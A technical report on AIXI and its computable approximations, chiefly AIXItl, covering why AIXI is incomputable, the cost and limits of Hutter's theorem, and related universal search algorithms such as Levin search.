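# Computable approximations of AIXI: their computational cost and the training signal they would need

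## What AIXI is and why no computer can run it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict data from an unknown source with sequential decision theory, the study of how to act when one knows the odds. An AIXI agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

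Researchers use AIXI mainly as a standard of comparison. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a score for machine intelligence as an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, but neither the agent nor the score is computable. A real machine can therefore only run an approximation of AIXI, and whether that is practical depends on how much computation it needs and whether the data it receives are enough to learn from.

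### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (anything from a single bit to a video frame) and a numerical reward $r_k$. A policy is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as programs that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

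The agent's task is to maximise the sum of future rewards. Hutter illustrates this with a series of chess games, played one move per cycle, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would play terribly, since almost no single move earns a reward. The agent's horizon is the number of cycles over which it adds up reward, and in the chess example it has to be much longer than a game.

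The setup assumes very little about the environment. The environment need not reset, stay the same over time or reveal its full state, and the agent might encounter any given situation only once.

### Programs as hypotheses

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer, with unlimited memory, that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes one chosen universal Turing machine, the reference machine, print $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A million random bits almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. Choosing a different reference machine would change $K(x)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever $x$ is.

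Solomonoff's universal prior gives every $n$-bit program a weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is the probability that the first $n$ bits fed to the reference machine spell out that program if a fair coin flip determines each bit.

AIXI uses environment programs, which take the agent's actions and return percepts. Suppose for simplicity that an agent has two buttons, left and right, and that only three environment programs exist. The agent presses left three times and receives rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

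| Environment program | Length | Weight | Share at start | After cycle 1 (reward 1) | After cycle 2 (reward 1) | After cycle 3 (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays 1, right pays 0 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 78.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Right pays 1, left pays 0 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Left pays 1 in cycles 1 and 2, right pays 1 from cycle 3 on | 8 bits | 1/256 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 100% |

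Updating here eliminates every program whose output disagrees with the history and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. The 8-bit program starts with 1/32 of the 3-bit program's weight, and that ratio holds until an observation rules one of them out. In the full prior, infinitely many longer programs would also remain after the third cycle, but a 12-bit one would have only a sixteenth of the 8-bit program's weight. Hypotheses that give probabilities instead of definite outputs lose weight gradually. If one assigned probability ½ to every percept, its weight would fall by a factor of 1,024 in ten cycles.

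This method works very well for pure prediction. Solomonoff proved that if a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, the total expected squared error of the universal prediction over the whole infinite sequence is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the main term is about 347. Ignoring the constant, the predicted probability can differ from the true probability by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 bits in expectation.

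### The formula

With a horizon that ends at cycle $m$, AIXI's action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $q$ is an environment program and $\ell(q)$ is its length. It is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum adds the weights of all environment programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, return exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Those sequences include the past, so a program that contradicts the history contributes nothing, which is the elimination in the table. The bracketed term is the total reward from now until the horizon.

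The alternating sums and maxima search through possible futures. Each sum over $e$ averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action. The agent chooses $a_{k+1}$ after receiving $e_k$, so the choice can depend on it. If all the maxima were on the left, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions in advance. The alternation also gives the agent a reason to explore, because an action that yields little reward now but reveals which program is true is valued for the better choices it makes possible later. The agent carries out only the first action of the plan, receives a real percept, and repeats the entire calculation.

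In the button example, with a horizon of one cycle, pressing left has an expected reward of 33/41 (about 0.80) and pressing right has 8/41 (about 0.20), so the agent presses left.

More recent papers write the same definition more compactly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) treats the weighted sum over environments as a single "mixture environment" $\xi$ and defines AIXI as the optimal policy in $\xi$. Many of these papers also replace the fixed end point $m$ with a discount, which gives later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite over an infinite horizon.

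### Why no algorithm computes it

With a finite horizon, the search through futures is finite, but the sum over programs cannot be computed. Evaluating it would require running every environment program and checking its output against the history. Some programs take a very long time to return the next percept, and others loop forever without returning it. Telling these apart in general is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

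One also cannot discard the bad programs beforehand. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute genuine probability distributions, so AIXI has to keep hypotheses that may at some point stop producing percepts. One can run all the programs in parallel and add each program's weight when its output matches. The running total only rises towards the true value, but one can never tell how much weight is still to come.

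This leaves open whether some cleverer method could find AIXI's action without evaluating the sum. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, rule that out for every reference machine with a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy. Then one can write an environment program that contains a copy of it. This environment pays 0 for as long as the agent does what the copy does, and pays 1 in every cycle once the agent has deviated.
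2. The environment is computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive weight $w$.
3. Put AIXI in this environment. It never deviates, because the copy is AIXI, and so it earns 0 forever. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's it learns to predict its own rewards correctly, so the reward it expects (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrinks towards 0 and eventually drops below $w$.
4. The environment has matched the whole history, so it still has weight of at least $w$, and in that environment a deviation would pay in full. The expected reward from deviating is therefore at least $w$.
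5. An agent that maximises expected reward would deviate at that point. AIXI does not, which is a contradiction.

AIXI is incomputable because the environment is unknown. Leike and Hutter show that if the environment is known, computable and certain never to stop responding, an algorithm can find a policy as close to optimal as one likes.

### Limit computability

There are degrees of incomputability. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converges on it. Leike and Hutter think of this as an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point to take its current guess.

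For example, we can approximate the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. The recorded length can only fall, and after finitely many steps it equals $K(x)$. But we can't generally tell when it has, because a shorter program that prints $x$ might still be running. If there were a computable bound on the number of steps needed, we could stop at that bound and read off $K(x)$. Since $K$ is not computable, no such bound exists.

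Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal used to guide practical research should at least be limit computable, and they show that AIXI in its original infinite-horizon form is not. Two features of the definition cause this. First, AIXI must choose the action with the highest value, but when two actions have exactly the same value, successive approximations can never establish whether the values are equal or merely very close. Second, the original definition counts reward only in histories that go on forever, and no finite computation can confirm that a history will. The second feature also leads to odd choices. For example, if one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the environment then continues forever without further reward, AIXI chooses the tiny reward under the original definition.

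To deal with ties, one can settle for an ε-optimal policy, whose value is always within some small ε of the best. To deal with the second problem, one can redefine value so that all reward counts, including reward in histories that end. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable on every reference machine, and ε can shrink towards zero over time. I think these are small concessions, but they don't improve AIXI's running time, which is the subject of this report.

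Limit computability doesn't tell us how long a program must run before its answer is close to correct. Leike and Hutter write that the answer will be close if the program "ran long enough (which we do not know)". They show that for some reference machines, even a policy within 1/9 of optimal is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, so no computable bound on the running time exists for those machines. The same caution applies to later limit-computable results, such as the strategies in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which approach an equilibrium even when the game is unknown.

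The proof that AIXI is not limit computable covers only the original infinite-horizon definition and uses a specially built reference machine. Leike and Hutter's bounds leave open whether exactly optimal AIXI is limit computable for a finite lifetime or with the redefined value. Every version of AIXI is still incomputable, whichever reference machine is used.

### What orders of growth leave out

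For algorithms that do finish, computer scientists usually compare running times by order of growth. An algorithm takes $O(g(n))$ steps on inputs of size $n$ if there is a constant $C$ such that, for all large enough inputs, it takes at most $C \cdot g(n)$ steps. The notation drops the multiplicative constant $C$, which scales the running time by the same factor on every input, and additive constants, which are fixed amounts of work the algorithm does once, such as a trillion-step setup phase.

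Either the order of growth or the constant factor can determine whether an algorithm is usable. For example, an algorithm that needs $10^{30} \cdot n$ steps has a better order of growth than one that needs $n^2$, but it is slower on every input with fewer than $10^{30}$ entries, which includes every input anyone will ever have.

Multiplication is a real example. The school method takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for two $n$-bit numbers. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* that $O(n \log n)$ steps suffice, but their recursive method starts only at $2^{1729^{12}}$ bits, where the exponent $1729^{12}$ is about $7 \times 10^{38}$. Below that size, they use any convenient older method. Harvey notes in The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?* that a number that long would not fit in the observable universe, even with one digit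 written on each hydrogen atom. He and van der Hoeven did not try to keep the constants small, and Harvey hopes that refinements will make the method usable for numbers with billions or trillions of digits.

Some algorithms with a better order of growth have small constants, though, so one has to check the constant for each algorithm. Karatsuba's method, from 1962, also has a better order of growth than the school method, and its overhead is a few extra additions. For 12 × 34, it computes 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, then gets the middle term from 21 − 3 − 8 = 10. This takes three multiplications instead of the school method's four. That is pointless for two-digit numbers, as Scientific American says of the same example, but it saves real time on larger ones.

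### Computable, affordable, learnable

Arguments about whether AIXI is "possible" often run together three questions that have separate answers.

Something is computable if an algorithm for it exists, however much time and memory it needs. Perfect chess is computable because a program could search the whole game tree. AIXI is not computable, but it has computable variants, and Hutter's best-known one is AIXItl.

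Whether a computable algorithm can be run in practice depends on the actual number of steps it takes, constants included. Planning in a known environment is computable, but the search tree grows exponentially with the number of cycles. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, it has about a million branches after ten cycles and about $10^{30}$ after fifty. Hutter had in mind an agent that exchanges some 65,000 bits with the world per cycle and lives for about four billion cycles. Given the true environment, an algorithm for that agent exists, but nobody could ever run it. *From AGI to ASI* makes a similar point about brute-force approximations of AIXI, which would need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence.

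Whether an agent can learn from its data is a separate question that computing power does not settle. In the earlier example, the 3-bit and 8-bit programs have produced identical histories after two presses of the left button. Even an agent with infinite computing power could not tell which program is true until it saw the third cycle.

Solomonoff's error bound covers prediction, but an acting agent's choices also affect the data it receives. Hutter concedes that no comparable bound can hold for acting agents in general, because an environment might, for instance, punish one wrong first move forever. A badly chosen prior can also prevent learning. Suppose the reference machine gives a very short program to an environment in which pressing right ends all reward for good. AIXI may then never press right, and nothing it sees while pressing left will correct it. *Embedded Universal Predictive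 Intelligence* (2025) reviews results of this kind, in which the choice of universal prior keeps AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. Deliberate exploration can fix this in theory, though it requires the agent to try actions that its own beliefs count as mistakes. The agent might, for example, act for a while as if one hypothesis, drawn at random according to its current weight, were true. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an exploring agent that is limit computable and whose average performance approaches the optimum.

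## AIXItl: the algorithm, its guarantee and its constant

AIXItl is a version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run, given enough time and memory. It considers only policy programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle, where the designer chooses $l$ and $t$ in advance. Each policy program computes a policy, so it is a complete candidate agent. AIXItl first appeared in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 technical report that also introduced AIXI.

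Ideally, an agent would take at most $t$ steps per cycle and do at least as well as every other program under the same limit. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, so he constructs one that takes $c \cdot t$ steps, where $c$ is a constant. It runs every program of at most $l$ bits and acts on the best suggestion. There are about $2^l$ such programs, so $c$ is about $2^l$. The agent also needs a computable way to tell which suggestion is best, and most of the construction deals with this.

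### Programs that estimate their own value

AIXI in effect ranks policies by their universal value, which is their expected total reward across all environment programs, weighted by the universal prior. This value is incomputable, but one can approximate it from below by adding up the weighted rewards from a few of the environment programs that match the history. If rewards are never negative, leaving out an environment can only lower the total.

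Hutter therefore has each policy program output an action and a number $w$, its estimate of its own universal value, in every cycle. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. A bad program could win by inflating $w$, so AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a formal proof that $w$ never exceeds the program's universal value, in any cycle and after any history. Hutter calls such a program a valid approximation.

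The two-button example from the previous section shows how this works. The horizon is again one cycle. Before the first press, the environments in which left pays have a total weight of 1/8 + 1/256 = 33/256, and the one in which right pays has a weight of 1/32 = 8/256. (Hutter doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1, since that would change every policy's value by the same factor.)

| Policy program | Action | Estimate $w$ | True value | Result |
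|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: simulates only the 3-bit environment | Left | 32/256 | 33/256 | Valid, and the highest valid estimate, so AIXItl presses left |
| B: simulates only the 5-bit environment | Right | 8/256 | 8/256 | Valid, but A's estimate is higher |
| C: presses left without simulating anything | Left | 0 | 33/256 | Valid, but never has any influence |
| D: presses right and always outputs 1 | Right | 256/256 | 8/256 | Excluded, because no proof of validity exists |

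In the full prior, infinitely many further environments would raise the true values, and the estimates of A, B and C would still be valid.

A program like A is easy to prove valid, because its code adds an environment's weight only after simulating that environment. Hutter points out that a program can also check its estimate in every cycle and output 0 whenever the check fails.

A policy program may count the weight of environment programs that it has no time to run. The shortest environment programs carry the most weight, but they are often slow. Hutter's example is a short, slow program that computes the digits of π and has a longer, faster equivalent. Given a proof that the two are equivalent, a policy program can run the fast one and count the weight of the slow one.

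### The algorithm

The designer sets a third limit, $l_P$, on the length of proofs. AIXItl then works as follows.

1. Generate every binary string of length $l_P$ and read each one as a possible proof in a fixed system of formal logic. Whenever a string proves that some program is a valid approximation, keep that program.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program produces no output within $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it and set its estimate to 0.
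4. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history so far.
5. Carry out the action with the highest estimate.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

The first three steps happen once, before the agent acts at all.

The history in step 4 contains the actions AIXItl took, which often differ from those a given program suggested. AIXItl doesn't remove a program for losing earlier rounds, because that program might make the best suggestion later. The programs also keep their working memory from one cycle to the next. Hutter considers this essential, and doubts that any practically interesting AI system starts its calculations from scratch each time it acts.

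### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter's theorem covers every policy program $p$ that meets three conditions: it has at most $l$ bits, it takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and a proof of at most $l_P$ bits shows that it is a valid approximation. AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such $p$. By definition, this means that in every cycle, after every possible history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as $p$'s. The costs are:

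- **Set-up:** $O(l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P})$ steps, once. There are $2^{l_P}$ strings, and checking whether one of them is a proof takes on the order of $l_P^2$ steps.
- **Each cycle:** $O(2^l \cdot t)$ steps.
- **AIXItl's own length:** $O(\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P))$ bits, because it consists of a fixed search routine and the three limits.

The theorem is easy to prove. AIXItl runs every program that meets the conditions and adopts the highest estimate, so no such program can have a higher estimate than AIXItl.

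Here $2^l$ is a multiplicative constant, and the set-up time is an additive one. AIXItl's total running time grows only linearly with the number of cycles, as it does for any agent that takes a fixed time per action. But Hutter calls the factor $2^l$ "unreasonably large", and says that the set-up time is usually far worse. A proof about a program has to contain that program, so $l_P$ is normally much larger than $l$. Suppose that $l$ is 60, $l_P$ is 600 and $t$ is a million. AIXItl would then have to act for about $10^{162}$ cycles before the time spent on them equalled the set-up time.

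Short descriptions of the theorem tend to leave out the word "provably". Hutter's own abstract describes an agent more intelligent than "any other time t and length l bounded agent", without mentioning proofs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, another of his papers, uses the phrase "time t and space l bounded agent", though $l$ limits the length of a program's code, not the memory it uses.

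He also sums up the theorem by saying that if any computable solution to AI problems exists, AIXItl is one. That claim is stronger than the theorem.

**A good program may be unable to justify its actions.** Program C in the table presses the correct button but has no influence. Hutter doubts that sophisticated policies could find good actions without some kind of justification, but he concedes that the justification might not translate into a high estimate of universal value. This gap is serious because successful AI programs can rely on unproven estimates. AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, rates positions with a neural network. Those ratings are learned guesses that can be too high, and they come without proof. A policy program built this way would have to output much lower estimates to qualify, and AIXItl might then follow a program that plays worse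 but has a higher provable estimate.

Some programs are valid, meaning that their estimates never exceed their true value, but have either no proof of this or only proofs longer than $l_P$.

**A high estimate now doesn't guarantee a high reward later.** Suppose program A has a plan that will earn a reward of 10, and its estimate in the first cycle is 10. AIXItl takes A's action. In the second cycle A is still on course for 10, but it runs short of time and outputs an estimate of 3, which is valid because it isn't too high. Program B would earn 4 from here and outputs 4, so AIXItl switches to B and ends up with 4. Its estimate was the highest in both cycles, as the theorem requires, but it would have earned 10 by staying with A.

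Hutter raises a related worry, that a program may be bad at continuing what another program started. His example is chess, where taking over another player's game is usually hard but changing players between games does no harm. He expects few problems in environments that divide into loosely connected episodes.

**The theorem assumes that the agent is separate from its environment.** *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game that AIXItl can't win, whatever the values of $t$ and $l$. A robot may trade goods worth \$1 for goods worth \$100, but only if it first rewrites its own program memory to commit to the trade. A small fixed program can do this easily. An AIXItl running on the robot chooses only the robot's outputs, not its own code, so it never gets the \$100.

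One commenter replied that AIXItl could output whole programs, which the robot would run before restoring AIXItl from a backup. That might work in this game, but the post describes another in which the opponent refuses to cooperate if the robot heats up. AIXItl can't choose to prevent the heating, because it runs an enormous number of programs before every action.

It is also unclear in what sense AIXItl approaches AIXI. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* states that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ grow. In his longer account from 2003, he says only that he expects this "in some sense". The more cautious wording is right, because AIXI in its original infinite-horizon form isn't limit computable on the reference machine that Leike and Hutter built for their proof, so AIXItl can't converge to it there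 as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ grow.

### AIXItl limits policies, not hypotheses

Many summaries describe $t$ and $l$ as limits on the environments that AIXItl considers. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) presents AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only environment models up to length $l$. In the comments on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, the post's author refers to a prior on which the universe can't be a program longer than $l$.

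In Hutter's construction, the limits $t$ and $l$ apply to policy programs. The universal value, which no estimate may exceed, is a sum over environment programs of every length and speed. If the true environment takes 10,000 bits to describe, AIXItl with $l = 60$ still allows for it, but considers only policies of up to 60 bits, and it may not be possible to prove much about how well those policies will do there.

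The mistake is understandable, because Hutter analyses an agent with limited environments just before he introduces AIXItl. This agent averages over all environment programs of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps, and then plans by searching through every possible future up to its horizon. He rejects it, and the costs and guarantees of the two agents are quite different:

| | AIXItl | Agent with limited environments |
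|---|---|---|
| What $l$ and $t$ limit | Policy programs | Environment programs |
| Set-up cost | $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ | No proof search |
| Cost per cycle | $2^l \cdot t$ | $2^l \cdot t \cdot (\text{actions} \times \text{percepts})^h$ for a horizon of $h$ cycles |
| What it should match or beat | Provably valid policies within the limits | Planners that know the environment and search every future |

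For an agent with limited environments, the last factor in the cost per cycle is the size of the search tree, about $10^{30}$ in the earlier example with fifty cycles. This makes the agent far too slow to be practical, even with a single hypothesis. AIXItl doesn't have this factor, because it leaves planning to the policy programs, which can use any shortcut that runs within $t$ steps.

Hutter's main objection to the agent with limited environments is that its guarantee is so weak. In chess, the agent would need $2^l \cdot t$ steps per move to beat any player that searches all continuations within $t$ steps. But searching all continuations is a poor way to play chess, so even without the factor of $2^l$, the agent would only be sure of beating poor players.

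Limiting the environments makes more sense for pure prediction. The horizon is a single cycle, so the planning factor is only 4 with binary data, and the method needs no proof search. Someone predicting a sequence could reasonably prefer the algorithm that the summaries describe.

### How large $l$ can be

The largest supercomputers perform roughly $10^{18}$ operations per second. (Fugaku, which Rathi lists as the fastest in 2021, managed about half of that.) In a year, such a machine performs about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations in its history. If one cycle costs exactly $2^l \cdot t$ operations, these budgets allow the following values of $l$:

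| Budget for one cycle | Operations | Largest $l$ if $t = 1$ | Largest $l$ if $t$ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second on a supercomputer | $10^{18}$ | 59 | 39 |
| One year on a supercomputer | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 84 | 64 |
| The history of the universe | $10^{120}$ | 398 | 378 |

Each budget covers a single action. A budget of a million steps is small, since an ordinary laptop runs that many in about a millisecond.

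In ordinary text, where a character takes 8 bits, 64 bits is eight characters and 378 bits is 47 characters. More hardware barely helps, because each doubling of computing power adds only one bit to $l$. A machine a billion times faster would add 30 bits, or about four characters.

The set-up is even more restrictive. A year on the supercomputer is enough to check all candidate proofs of up to 72 bits, and all the computation the universe could have performed in its history would be enough for 381 bits. A usable proof must contain the program it is about and show that the program's estimates are valid in every cycle and after every history. Nobody could fit that into 381 bits, which hold only 47 characters.

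AIXItl also needs too much memory, because it keeps the working memory of every program from cycle to cycle. With $l = 64$ and just one byte per program, it needs about 18 exabytes ($1.8 \times 10^{19}$ bytes). Lloyd estimated the information content of the universe at about $10^{90}$ bits, which is enough for $l = 298$ at one bit per program. Rerunning every program from the first cycle each time could save memory, but the computation per cycle would then grow with the number of past cycles.

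The figure of $2^l$ counts every possible program. Many of them will fail the proof search, so the actual computation per cycle could be lower, but a naive search would not reduce it much. On a reference machine that ignores unused bits at the end of a program, one valid 20-bit program has $2^{44}$ padded copies at $l = 64$, and AIXItl would run every copy whose proof fits within $l_P$. A better implementation could remove the duplicates.

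A useful policy program receives the whole history as input and can learn from it, so it doesn't need to contain everything the agent will ever know. A compact learning algorithm might be enough. Suppose, optimistically, that a capable one fits into 300 lines of 30 characters each and compresses to 2 bits per character. Its length is then 18,000 bits, and the constant is $2^{18{,}000}$, or about $10^{5{,}400}$. Even if a tenth of that length were enough, the constant would be about $10^{540}$, which is still far beyond what the universe could have computed.

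### What the theorem is worth

Critics call AIXItl brute-force search. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *I dream of AIXI* describes it as testing all the programs you can and using the best one, and adds that it is optimal only compared with the programs it can test. Hutter doesn't deny that this is brute force, though defenders sometimes do. He writes that AIXItl finds its proofs by "blind exhaustive search" and checks all behaviours up to length $l$. In his view, this makes it inferior to human thinking only in computation time, not in the quality of its output.

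Some critics go further and say that the theorem is close to a tautology, because no method can do better than trying everything if you know nothing about a problem and learn nothing from a failed attempt about where to look next. Real problems have structure, and an agent that uses it will outperform one that tries everything.

Hutter's universal prior strongly favours simple environments rather than treating all environments as equally likely. The theorem also covers programs with built-in knowledge, because AIXItl searches over methods, including those that exploit structure. If a program with built-in knowledge of chess or physics is short enough, fast enough and provably valid, AIXItl's estimate will be at least as high as that program's.

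But the critics are right about the practical consequence, because the theorem compares agents that use very different amounts of computation. In a year of supercomputer time, AIXItl can choose one action, matching the estimates of every provably valid 64-bit program that runs for a million steps. The same computer could instead run a single program of any length for $3 \times 10^{25}$ steps in that year. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXItl would beat that program, and there is no reason to expect it to.

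Critics also note that most problems that seem to require brute force turn out to have better solutions, and that one can often cut the search to about the square root of its original size. That would replace $2^l$ with $2^{l/2}$ and double the largest feasible $l$. For a year on the supercomputer with a million steps per program, $l$ would rise from 64 to 129 bits, or from eight characters to sixteen. With all the computation in the history of the universe, $l$ would reach 757 bits, which is still less than 100 characters, so making AIXItl practical would take a much larger reduction.

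*AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page on Hutter's website, collects unsigned messages from a mailing list on general AI. One contributor says that the constant may be very large and that AIXItl is therefore not a good way to build an AI. Another accepts that the cost is exponential but estimates, without giving a calculation, that the exponent can be small enough in practice for human-level AI on ordinary chips.

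The claim isn't credible if it is about AIXItl itself. An agent that acts once per second on a supercomputer, with a million steps per program, can run AIXItl with $l$ no higher than 39, so human-level intelligence would have to fit into five characters. The contributor may have had another algorithm in mind, with an exponent that measures something else. Rogers (2004) drew a similar distinction in *Structure of AI*, a message to a different mailing list. He called the theoretically pure system "utterly intractable", mainly because of its universal induction, and said that the real problem was to find a tractable form of induction. He knew of no useful and tractable approximation in the literature at the time.

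One way to shrink $l$ is to choose a reference machine whose language has built-in operations that make useful programs very short. For example, if a language has about 1,000 library routines, naming one takes 10 bits, so a program of 39 bits can call three of them. If the routines are good enough, three calls might do something impressive. But then the human programmers who chose the routines have already done most of the work of finding the program. In the extreme case, the language has a one-bit instruction that runs an excellent agent, and the search is fast because somebody found that agent beforehand.

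The reference machine also determines what counts as a good policy, because it fixes the weight of every environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that if agents are scored with a different universal prior from the one AIXI uses, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the highest. AIXItl's estimates are lower bounds on value under one particular prior, so a high estimate is weak evidence of a good policy for someone who has good reason to prefer another prior. A designer who picks the reference machine just to make $l$ small could therefore end up with an agent that does well under that machine's prior but poorly in the environments that matter to the designer.

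Another LessWrong post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, gives an argument that the exponent must be large. It proposes that every program with general intelligence has a high Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. This measure adds the length of a program that generates the object to the logarithm of that program's running time, so it reflects how long a systematic search would need to find the object. A short program can't have high complexity by this measure, because a program that prints it is also short and runs quickly. If the post is right, every generally intelligent program is long, and the $l$ that AIXItl would need is too large to be feasible in any reasonable language.

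Evolution produced general intelligence, which seems to count against this hypothesis, but the post argues that evolution may have been extremely lucky, and that we would see its success however unlikely it was, since otherwise nobody would be here. That makes the hypothesis hard to test. The post bases it on suggestive links with NP-complete problems, which have no known fast general method, and on the timing of events in human evolution. It claims only a significant probability that the hypothesis is true.

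Hutter presents AIXItl as only a first step towards a computable universal agent. He notes that Levin search, an older universal method for inverting functions, has the same factor of $2^l$, but researchers have applied it successfully to a variety of problems. A direct implementation of AIXItl might therefore work in toy environments. For larger environments, he suggests replacing blind enumeration with heuristic search, genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers. He expects that it will be very difficult to remove the factor of $2^l$ altogether without giving up universality.

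## Other universal algorithms and where their constants go

AIXItl runs every policy program of up to $l$ bits, which multiplies its running time by about $2^l$. Some other universal algorithms have a much smaller factor, and one brings it down to 5. None of them avoids exponential overhead altogether. They move it into a one-off search, the choice of programming language or the length of the algorithm itself, or they give up some generality.

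### Levin search

Leonid Levin published his universal search method in 1973. It solves inversion problems, where an answer may be hard to find but is easy to check. Factoring is an example, since multiplying the proposed factors quickly shows whether they are correct. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each $n$-bit program a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the computing time, and checks their outputs.

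One way to organise this is in phases. In phase $i$, every program of $n \le i$ bits starts afresh and runs for $2^{i-n}$ steps. Suppose only four programs exist and only C finds the factors, in 10 steps including the check. The table gives the number of steps each program runs.

| Phase | A (1 bit) | B (2 bits) | C (3 bits) | D (3 bits) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
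| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 60 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 124 |
| 7 | 64 | 32 | 10 (solved) | – | 230 |

C gets an eighth of the time, so a schedule that saved each program's progress would need about 80 steps. Restarting the programs in every phase raises the total to 230. Apart from this scheduling overhead, Levin search takes at most $2^n$ times as long as any $n$-bit program that solves the problem.

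The designer doesn't have to set a length limit in advance, and checking the answers replaces the proof search. If a 20-bit program solves the problem, the factor is only about a million, but for the 18,000-bit learning algorithm imagined in the previous section, it is again about $10^{5{,}400}$.

Levin search also can't do what AIXI does. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* lists reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, among the problems that do not fit the method. An agent has no quick way to check that an action has the highest expected total reward.

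The same paper describes a simpler variant of Levin search that shows how large a constant factor can be. The variant gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the next program, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215..., so the $k$-th program runs once every $2^k$ steps. Hutter points out that this variant is slower than Levin search by only a constant factor, because Levin search is itself a program on the list. If the list is in order of length and Levin search takes 100 bits to write down, its position is around $2^{100}$, and the constant is 2 to the power of $2^{100}$.

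### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm in that paper covers any problem with a formal specification, including those whose answers are hard to check. It avoids the factor of $2^n$ by finding out which programs are correct and fast before it runs any of them for long. Given an input $x$, it runs three processes side by side:

- **Process A, with 10% of the time,** goes through all possible proofs. Whenever one shows that a program $p$ always gives the right output and never takes more than $t_p(x)$ steps, A adds $p$ and its time limit $t_p$ to a list.
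- **Process B, with 10% of the time,** calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the actual input and keeps track of the lowest. It divides its time among them by length, as Levin search does.
- **Process C, with 80% of the time,** takes the program with the lowest limit so far and runs it for 1 step, then 2, then 4, then 8. Before each run it switches to a better program if B has found one. It stops when a run produces the answer.

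Hutter proves that for every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the number of steps it takes to calculate the limit $t_p(x)$. The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its repeated runs can take up to four times the limit, and it has only 80% of the computing time.

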